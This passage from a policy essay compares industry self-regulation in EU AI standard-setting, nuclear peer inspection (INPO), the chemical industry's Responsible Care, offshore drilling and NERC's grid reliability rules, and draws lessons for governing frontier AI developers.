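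The Commission replied that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that civil society had more experts on this committee than on those for other safety laws. On secrecy, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the standards bodies' code of conduct, which every participant must respect, and called transparency a key principle of standard-setting. The same code forbids participants to reveal who else attended. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission had handled the process, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

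Headcounts also don't show how the committee decides. National standards bodies vote on finished drafts, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries make the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader presents the position its national committee has agreed but can't change it.

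The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has a right to take part on behalf of workers, and three other groups have the same right on behalf of consumers, small firms and the environment. All four receive EU money but have no vote. A member of one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people really followed the work and at most five wrote the text. With so few people active, even a union with one overworked expert can change a sentence, though a company with four full-time experts can change many more.

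American technology companies wanted Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that lets a business choose its own AI objectives, as its standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor on quality management. Other experts objected that the standard covers how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates product safety. The standard's definition of risk also included risks to the organisation, which might have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits.

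Despite industry's numbers on the committee, the companies didn't get their way. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required, and the Commission confirmed that the international version didn't fit the Act. Some members resisted, and they could point to the law and to the Commission, which had to approve the result. But the companies still supplied the draft that everyone else had to start from.

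The argument delayed the standards by more than a year. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were stalling to keep the work at the international level. That is possible, but a committee of more than 200 people trying to turn fundamental rights into technical tests would have been slow anyway. Small firms lose the most from the delay because they can least afford lawyers to interpret the Act without a standard.

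CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October they adopted emergency measures to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. These included small drafting groups and permission to skip a final vote on some standards. That December, ETUC was still trying to bring more people into the drafting through its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Skipping a vote saves months but removes a chance for groups outside industry to get national delegations to object.

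In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to move the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even a standard finished on the new schedule needs the Commission's approval before it carries a presumption of conformity.

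Probably the most important lesson from the European case so far is that when a government makes its law depend on a private committee, the committee gains some control over when the law starts. Companies can benefit from a delay even if nobody sabotages the work. In the boiler case, by contrast, Massachusetts had its own rules in force years before ASME published anything, so a slow committee would have left manufacturers facing state law.

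### A code with independent drafters

For general-purpose AI models, the European Commission instead appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write a code of practice. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

The chairs published a first draft in November 2024 and the final code in July 2025. They missed their legal deadline by about two months, a shorter delay than JTC 21's. A small group with authority over the text can settle arguments that would take a consensus committee a year.

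Developers still had better access than anyone else, including workshops with the chairs that were closed to other participants. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early in the process. But the chairs kept control of the drafting, so Corporate Europe Observatory had overstated the companies' role when it predicted earlier that they would do most of the work on the code.

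The text became softer in several places. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also asks for outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The public may see only a summary of a developer's safety documents, and in some cases no summary.

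Some of these changes are defensible. Few organisations can competently test a frontier model for weapons risks, and a shorter list of dangers may get more careful attention. The weakest point is that each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, much as under ISO/IEC 42001. The code at least requires the developer to record that decision and send it to the Commission's AI Office. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as short as two days when a model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure.

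Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Developers didn't draft the code, but they had some bargaining power because the Commission wanted their signatures. The code is voluntary, and the Commission would have been embarrassed if most of the leading companies had refused to sign. Using independent drafters keeps a company's employees off the committee, but the government still wants the company to take part.

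Although Meta refused to sign, the Act's duties still apply to it, and it has to show by other means that it meets them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

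## Nuclear operators, chemical makers and offshore drillers: peer pressure with and without sanctions

Standards committees write rules and mostly leave inspection to others. After 1979, American nuclear operators instead left the binding rules to a federal agency and began inspecting each other. Chemical makers and offshore drillers also organised themselves after disasters, but gave their industry bodies much less power to check on members. Comparing the three industries gives a rough test of how much companies can achieve by pressuring one another, and when they need a regulator behind them.

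### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, kept all its powers. INPO answers to a board of mostly utility chief executives and, unlike the industry body for the power grid, has no formal supervising agency.

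*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected plants. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site once every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit only. The team spent about two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. It also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched industry salaries so that its staff could know as much about reactors as the people they inspected.

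INPO graded each site from one (best) to five. About 40 per cent of sites got a one, and 10 to 15 per cent got a three or four. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a four had to explain the grade on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a one. A former head of nuclear operations compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

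Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage to its members' own nuclear plants, also charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none had ever tried to do.

Harm to the public comes under a separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what operators owe after an accident. Since 1975, if claims exceed the insurance on the damaged plant, the owners of every other large reactor in the country have had to contribute. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and gives it much of the credit for INPO's creation in 1979. That probably overstates its influence, because the most an owner could owe at the time was $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was small next to the cost of a reactor. Congress raised the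 limit to $63 million in 1988, and it is now about $158 million. No accident has ever triggered the payments.

The utilities had more to fear from politics, because another meltdown might have led the government to close all their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees's standard book on INPO, takes its title from this shared risk. Rees found that the utilities had kept to themselves before Three Mile Island, but afterwards treated a badly run plant anywhere as a threat to their own.

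### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO's admirers often cite Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and several top executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism. But a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, casts doubt on whether INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the utility, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

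Pate's letter says INPO warned the company's leaders in December 1984 that performance was declining. A year later INPO gave Peach Bottom the lowest grade, a five. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. In late 1986 INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to four. Meanwhile, according to interviews the company later conducted, control room operators were sleeping on shift, playing video games and having rubber band fights. Six contract engineers reported the problems to the company's managers without result, then went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987.

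The worst possible grade, followed by more than a year of private pressure, had failed to change the company. According to the oil spill commission, a grade of five triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running after it got one. NEIL, the insurer, had been entitled to INPO's reports on the company's plants since 1984, but evidently hadn't forced a change either. The NRC had criticised the plant's management in June 1986, but it also let the reactors run until the engineers came forward.

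INPO was harsh after the shutdown. Pate told Philadelphia Electric's board that operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and put the main blame on headquarters. He asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. INPO's criticism was much harder to ignore once the reactors were off, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart and the closure was costing it heavily. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the total at about $250 million, including the company's share of a $1.25 million fine.

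### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors have become much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. The oil spill commission reported that radiation accident rates had fallen to about a sixth of their 1980s level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC rewrote many of its own rules after Three Mile Island, including those on operator training. Staff gained experience, some of the worst plants closed, and owners had a strong financial reason to avoid stoppages. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. INPO's Jeff Place, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), said the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit.

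INPO is even harder to judge because it shares a plant's results only with utility chief executives and site managers, though it tells the NRC about serious problems. Operators may admit more mistakes if they don't expect them to be made public, but outsiders can't check whether good grades go to safe plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

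The worst known failure since Three Mile Island came at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, so INPO's teams must have visited while it was happening. The NRC had wanted plants at risk of such leaks to inspect their lids by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

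INPO and an industry advisory group later wrote new guidance, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Davis-Besse had faced peer inspection, a mutual insurer and a powerful regulator, but the regulator gave too much weight to the owner's costs. Shared inspections are less useful if everyone involved has the same reason to keep the plant running.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it a few years later and made it compulsory for members. The association had long worked to protect its members from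 government regulation, and Responsible Care was partly an attempt to pre-empt it.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six chemical industry codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what programmes to run but not what results to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. A board member of the industry's association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled any for breaking the codes.

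Members were also supposed to be open with the public. In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 facilities and asked nine questions about their safety and environmental policies. Only about 19 answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association added peer reviews in 1996, but these looked at management processes and did not audit legal compliance. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

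### Pollution and accidents

American factories must report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals, which makes Responsible Care easier to evaluate than INPO. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility should emit given its size and line of business. They counted a facility as dirty for its type if it emitted more than this estimate.

King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than other firms. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about two. However, when they allowed for fixed differences between firms, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so that test had little power to detect an effect of membership. The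 study is good evidence that members didn't improve faster than non-members, but weak evidence that membership slowed their improvement.

Firms may have joined because they were already struggling to cut pollution. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local politicians force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care takes less extra work because the company has already done some of it. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like this one with similar plants outside the programme should show the effect of membership.

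By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress. The effect is surprisingly large and may have another explanation. A company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would look the same in the data. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also found no improvement among members, but it estimated the increase at 7 to 9 per cent and found it only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither paper found evidence that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

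Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, which would be a fall of about 15 per cent from the same starting point. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

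A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have good reason to follow sound advice on preventing one, even if nobody checks. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions, however, goes to the neighbours. Peer advice without sanctions seems to help companies do what is already in their interest.

The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in 2005. Andrew King, quoted in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that, according to a government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. Li and colleagues compared how accidents changed at members and non-members after 2005 and found that certification made no significant difference. They also cite a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members cut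 pollution more than other plants once certification began. If that is right, outside checks helped most where companies had the least reason of their own to comply.

| Study | Sample | Result for members, compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Pollution fell no faster, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Pollution 15.9% higher |
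| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Li and colleagues | 1,460 facilities, 1995–2010 | No significant change in accidents from certification |

### The oil lobby writes the drilling rules

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven men and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. The commission that investigated found problems well beyond BP, including in how the industry wrote its safety standards.

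The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbyist, wrote many of those standards, and the Interior Department often adopted them as binding regulations. People in the industry told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well and none at all for the pressure test that shows whether the seal is holding, both of which had gone wrong on the Deepwater Horizon.

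API had also spent years resisting a rule requiring every company to run a full safety management system. Britain had adopted a similar approach after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The Interior Department announced such a rule in September 2010, five months after the blowout.

This is a clearer case of capture than most. A lobbying group drafted the rules, and the department that was supposed to judge them often lacked the expertise to see what was missing. Because API works by consensus, its least careful members could also keep a standard weak.

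API rejected the criticism, and its director for exploration and production accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" over one incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). A single accident is poor evidence of how safe an industry is, but the commission also counted 79 incidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the Gulf. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in the work or in how countries count deaths could explain some of that gap, but it is hard to blame on company culture alone, since the companies working in both places brought much of their culture with them.

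### What the drillers built instead

The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute like INPO, separate from API. In 2011 the industry instead created the Center for Offshore Safety inside API. Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, attacked the plan as business as usual in *Compromised API Set for Key Safety Role*.

The Center shares safety lessons, collects data from members and accredits the firms that audit their safety management systems. Federal rules now require these audits, which gives the Center some legal force. But each drilling company hires its own auditor, much as accounting firms once chose their peer reviewers. The Center has no equivalent of INPO's inspection teams, and no one announces each company's grade in front of its competitors.

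Four large oil companies also committed $1 billion to a company that keeps equipment ready to capture oil from a blown-out well. The commission welcomed this but worried that the commitment wouldn't last. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, the industry had promised to fund research into cleaning up spills but lost interest as memories faded.

An exact copy of INPO might not have worked offshore. Reactors stay in one place and come in a few designs, whereas drillers move between very different sites and use technology they want to hide from competitors. Drillers also worried that joint safety rules could lead to antitrust suits.

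Drillers also had less financial reason to watch each other. The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators share the cost of each other's accidents, but no similar law makes drillers pay for each other's spills. A 1990 law capped a company's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken a regulation. The damage from Deepwater Horizon ran into the tens of billions of dollars. BP could pay, but a small driller would have gone bankrupt and left victims or taxpayers to pay most of it.

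### Is a shared fate enough?

A shared fate alone doesn't explain INPO's success. The usual explanation is that an accident at one nuclear utility could ruin them all, but chemical companies also shared a reputation, and offshore drillers shared the drilling moratorium that followed the BP spill. A shared fate gives each company much more reason to want the others to be careful than to be careful itself.

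Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a safety measure that would save each of the 20 companies in its industry, including itself, $2 million in expected losses. The industry would gain $30 million overall, but the company paying for the measure would lose $8 million, so it will probably wait for the others to act first. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation. The other companies would gladly make it pay, but they can do so only if they can see what it is doing and punish it.

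INPO's inspectors could identify problems at nuclear plants, but the power to punish operators lay with the NRC. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant, nothing changed until the NRC intervened.

American power companies behaved differently when no regulator was ready to step in. They opposed government rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, and relied on a voluntary plan instead, while the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam at a coal plant in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors that INPO inspected. One dam failure proves little, but it suggests that utilities are not simply more public-spirited than oil companies.

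Before 1979, a powerful regulator and shared risk were not enough to make utilities take the danger of an accident seriously. The NRC could already close plants, and an accident at one would have hurt every utility just as badly as it would later, but the utilities only changed their attitude after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Waiting for an accident might be too late in an industry whose first big one could be much worse.

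### How far AI developers share the nuclear position

Frontier AI developers look more like nuclear operators than chemical makers in three respects. Their chief executives could fit into one room, as the utilities' did, while the chemical industry had well over a thousand firms. A catastrophe at one developer could easily lead to harsh laws for the rest. Developers also have expertise that governments struggle to hire.

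Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers. In 1979 most nuclear utilities were local monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to another utility. An AI company that delays a model for more testing may well lose customers, investors and staff to competitors. If it had a moderately bad accident, its competitors might even gain, because its customers could switch to them in an afternoon. An accident at one AI developer would probably hurt the others only if it was bad enough to turn the public or the government against all of them.

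Competition doesn't always make safety worse. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these plants improved after the sales. But a reactor makes money by running without interruption, which also tends to require good maintenance, whereas an AI company can make money by releasing a model before anyone knows how safe it is.

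Peer inspection would also be awkward among AI developers. INPO borrows engineers from other utilities, and these engineers can learn from a plant without taking business from it. An engineer from one AI developer who inspected another would see training methods that were valuable to their own employer, and might have a reason to be unfair. A body with permanent staff could avoid much of this, as long as its inspectors didn't leave for a developer soon afterwards.

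AI developers also have no counterpart to NEIL, and no American agency licenses their models as the NRC licenses reactors. If a developer got the equivalent of a five, the other chief executives could tell it to improve, but it could carry on regardless, as Philadelphia Electric did.

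## The North American power grid: an industry body under a federal supervisor

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the companies that generate and transmit electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it in the United States, whereas the body through which nuclear operators inspect each other has no formal supervising agency. Google has pointed to NERC as a model for AI.

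### The 2003 blackout

The industry founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. For almost four decades, companies followed its rules voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, and operators at the utility FirstEnergy didn't realise how serious the problems on their system were. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario had lost power. NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS* puts the damage at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

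NERC concluded in its own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, that several companies had broken its rules and that the breaches contributed directly to the start of the blackout. The industry already knew what the rules should be. According to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), the Task Force found that the causes were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages. It called for binding standards and for funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw.

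The Senate had already debated in 2002 who should write binding rules. A bill gave the job to FERC, while an amendment by Senator Craig Thomas gave it to an industry-run body. Thomas argued that NERC had the technical knowledge and was better placed to deal with Canada and Mexico, which share parts of the grid. The Senate sided with Thomas, and Congress enacted nearly the same language in August 2005. FERC certified NERC the next year, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007.

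### How members make a standard

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. A committee elected by the industry's various interests decides whether to proceed, and a drafting team made up mostly of company engineers writes the text. After a public comment period, the draft goes to a vote.

Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large electricity users and government bodies. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), NERC calculates the share of voters in each segment who approve a draft, then averages those shares. A draft needs an average of at least two thirds to pass. Suppose only two segments vote, and 60 of 300 generators approve along with all ten government bodies. The average of 20 and 100 per cent is 60 per cent, so the draft comes close to passing even though fewer than a quarter of the voters supported it.

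Voting by segment stops the largest group from winning on numbers alone. But a segment with fewer than ten voters gets only a tenth of a full vote for each voter, and the two segments for electricity users are chronically short of voters. A large utility that owns both power plants and transmission lines can vote in several segments. Electricity users therefore have less influence than the system appears to give them.

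If the ballot succeeds, NERC's board votes on the standard and sends it to FERC. The law requires the board to be independent of the companies that own and run the grid. Electricity users ultimately pay NERC's fees, so its members can't cut off its funding the way the accountants' professional body cut off its oversight board's.

### What FERC can and can't do

Under the 2005 law, FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to submit one on a particular subject. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to NERC's views on how a standard affects competition. FERC can't write a standard itself, whereas the SEC can amend the rules of the brokers' regulator.

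Members soon used their votes to block a rule that FERC had ordered in 2007. It would have required companies to identify the weakest component in certain transmission facilities and calculate how much more power could flow without that limit. A draft won 70.01 per cent in its first ballot in November 2008. Because some opponents had submitted comments, NERC's procedures required a second ballot, and support fell to 57.37 per cent. Opponents said the rule served a commercial purpose rather than reliability. NERC then wrote a new draft without the requirement.

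In March 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures so that just over a third of the vote could no longer block a federal order. NERC and the industry's trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards. FERC rejected that reading in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request* (2010). NERC had to propose a solution, but it could choose a different one from FERC's if it worked equally well. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a 2010 article in the *Energy Law Journal*, describes this as part of a wider conflict in which FERC found that NERC was ignoring some orders and responding too slowly to others.

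NERC then adopted a rule that lets its board approve a standard that members have voted down, if the standard responds to a federal order. The board didn't use the rule until 2024.

### Ten years of advice about the cold

In the first week of February 2011, freezing weather disabled power plants and cut gas supplies across the Southwest. About 4.4 million customers lost power over three days, according to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*. That August, federal and NERC staff recommended that plant owners maintain the insulation and heating on exposed pipes, put up windbreaks and train their staff for winter. They also suggested designing new plants to run at the lowest temperature on record for the nearest city.

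In September 2012 NERC's Standards Committee let a team start work on a possible binding rule. All five members worked for power companies, one of which, Salt River Project, had cut off customers during the 2011 freeze. By spring 2013 the team had a revised proposal almost ready for comment.

The team never sent out its proposal for a cold weather standard. On 2 April 2013, NERC staff told the team that two other NERC committees opposed a standard. NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013) records the committees' view that the root cause of the 2011 outages was "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices". The committees preferred a voluntary guideline. The team recommended dropping the project and acknowledged that most of the industry also wanted it dropped.

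The region had severe freezes in 1983 and 1989 as well as in 2011, which makes this decision harder to defend. Another cold spell caused outages in 2014, and NERC staff again advised plants to follow the guideline. After a near miss in January 2018, federal and NERC staff recommended a binding standard. NERC's *Comment Report* (2020) shows that in March 2020 it was still collecting comments on whether and how to begin work on one.

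So when the next great freeze arrived, no federal standard specifically required a power plant to prepare for cold weather.

### February 2021

Texas runs its own grid, and FERC has little say over electricity prices there, but the 2005 reliability law applies. On 15 February 2021 so many plants failed that the state's grid operator had to start cutting off customers to prevent a total collapse. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) adds up the generation unexpectedly unavailable across Texas and neighbouring states at each area's worst point. The total was 65,622 megawatts, more than four times the 2011 figure. Grid operators ordered the largest controlled power cuts in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days.

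At least 210 people died, most of them because of the power cuts. Some froze in their homes, and others died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy between $80 billion and $130 billion.

Freezing equipment caused 44 per cent of the plant failures. Problems with gas supply caused another 27 per cent, and NERC has no authority over gas wells or pipelines. A cold-weather standard for power plants could therefore have prevented only part of the disaster.

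The 2013 proposal might not have prevented even that part if it had only required plants to have a winter plan. Most generating units in the affected area had such a plan, though 78 did not. But 81 per cent of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures warmer than the lowest the plant was supposed to withstand, so the owners needed somebody to check that their protection worked.

### Four standards in four years

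In September 2021 FERC's chairman, Richard Glick, complained that the industry hadn't acted on the recommendations from 2011. Even after the disaster, NERC's Standards Committee voted to delay work on a stronger standard over a NERC vice president's objections, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Delays Action on Cold Weather SAR*.

FERC approved the first cold-weather standard in August 2021. The standard came out of the 2018 inquiry, mainly required plants to have a plan for cold weather, and did not take effect until April 2023. The November 2021 staff report went much further, calling for owners to retrofit existing plants and fix the causes of any failure (S&P Global, 2021). NERC responded with a separate standard, EOP-012, which has gone through three versions.

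| Standard | FERC approval | What it added | What FERC still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First standard | August 2021 | A winter plan for each plant | Staff called for retrofits and repairs |
| EOP-012-1 | February 2023 | Protection against a defined extreme temperature | No opting out by declaring a "constraint" |
| EOP-012-2 | June 2024 | Narrower exemptions | Clearer exemptions, outside checks and faster repairs |
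| EOP-012-3 | September 2025 | Outside approval of every exemption and extension | Data on how owners use the exemptions |

An engineer can calculate the extreme temperature in EOP-012. It is the level that a site's hourly winter temperatures have fallen below only 0.2 per cent of the time since 2000, or about four hours in an average winter. The first version of the standard required new plants to be able to run for 12 hours at that temperature.

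But it also let owners avoid the requirement by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint. A commercial constraint could mean that the work cost too much. FERC gave NERC 12 months to comply with an order to ensure that owners couldn't use these declarations to opt out.

Members voted down the revised standard twice. In December 2023, two months before the deadline, the chair of NERC's board warned that the board would use its special rule if the next ballot failed (Utility Dive, 2023). Members then passed a revised draft, and NERC met the deadline. The threat worked much as DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts. FERC approved the new version but demanded further changes within nine months, including a check on whether each exemption was valid.

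Members rejected two more drafts. On 4 April 2025 the board approved the third version without their approval, according to Utility Dive. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) brought it into force on 1 October, in time for the winter and earlier than under NERC's timetable.

The third version is much stricter. Regional enforcement bodies must approve every exemption, and owners must review each one at least every three years. Plants that start operating in or after October 2027 must be ready for extreme cold from the first day, unless they have an approved exemption.

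The rule still has weaknesses. An owner can seek an exemption by arguing that the cost of complying would force a plant to close early. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid operators both said that this test was too subjective. FERC declined to order another revision, partly because it thought companies needed certainty after more than four years of changes. Instead, it told NERC to report every two years, starting by October 2026, on how many exemptions owners request and receive.

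### Fines and compliance

NERC can fine a company after giving it a chance to be heard, and FERC can review the fine or impose its own. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but the largest penalties have been modest. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 violations of its security rules. The press identified the company as Duke Energy, which had revenue of about $25 billion that year.

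Companies report most violations themselves, and NERC lets them fix most minor ones without a fine. This encourages companies to admit mistakes, but violation totals depend heavily on what they choose to look for and disclose, so the totals are weak evidence of how many companies follow the rules. The totals also leave out dangers the rules don't cover. For example, NERC couldn't have fined a Texas plant in 2021 for failing to follow a voluntary guideline.

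### What the members' knowledge was worth

NERC's defenders can point to a better record on familiar problems. NERC says its standards have dealt successfully with "trees, training, and tools", the weaknesses behind the 2003 blackout. North America has had no uncontrolled blackout on that scale since, although one in September 2011 cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Blackouts as large as the one in 2003 are too rare for their absence to prove much, and better monitoring equipment has also helped.

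The best evidence in defence of this arrangement comes from the Texas disaster itself. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and if it stays too low, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. A NERC standard and the Texas operator's own rules required plants to stay connected for at least nine minutes at the level the frequency reached that night. Operators brought the frequency back up in a little over four minutes by cutting off customers. If plants had been allowed to disconnect sooner, another 17,000 megawatts of generation might have been lost, blacking out the whole state. This technical requirement, written by engineers who knew how generators behaved, probably saved many lives.

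Members' knowledge was also useful in the cold-weather dispute. Owners can't shut down all their plants for repairs at once, and an old plant that closes to avoid an expensive retrofit can't supply power in a freeze. NERC also argues that companies rarely challenge its standards after it submits them, because they have already given their views.

Members could have given FERC the same technical advice without a veto, so none of this explains why they needed one. The frequency rule protects every company's equipment from a collapse, whereas one owner pays for a retrofit that mostly benefits customers. To address this problem, the 2021 staff report recommended giving owners a chance to recover the cost.

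NERC is now changing how members vote, under a plan its board accepted in February 2026, according to MRO's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* (2026). The industry services firm NAES reports that a body of about 24 members will replace the large ballot pools, and warns that this could reduce the range of expertise. A smaller body should be quicker, but not necessarily more willing to approve expensive rules.

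### What the missing power cost

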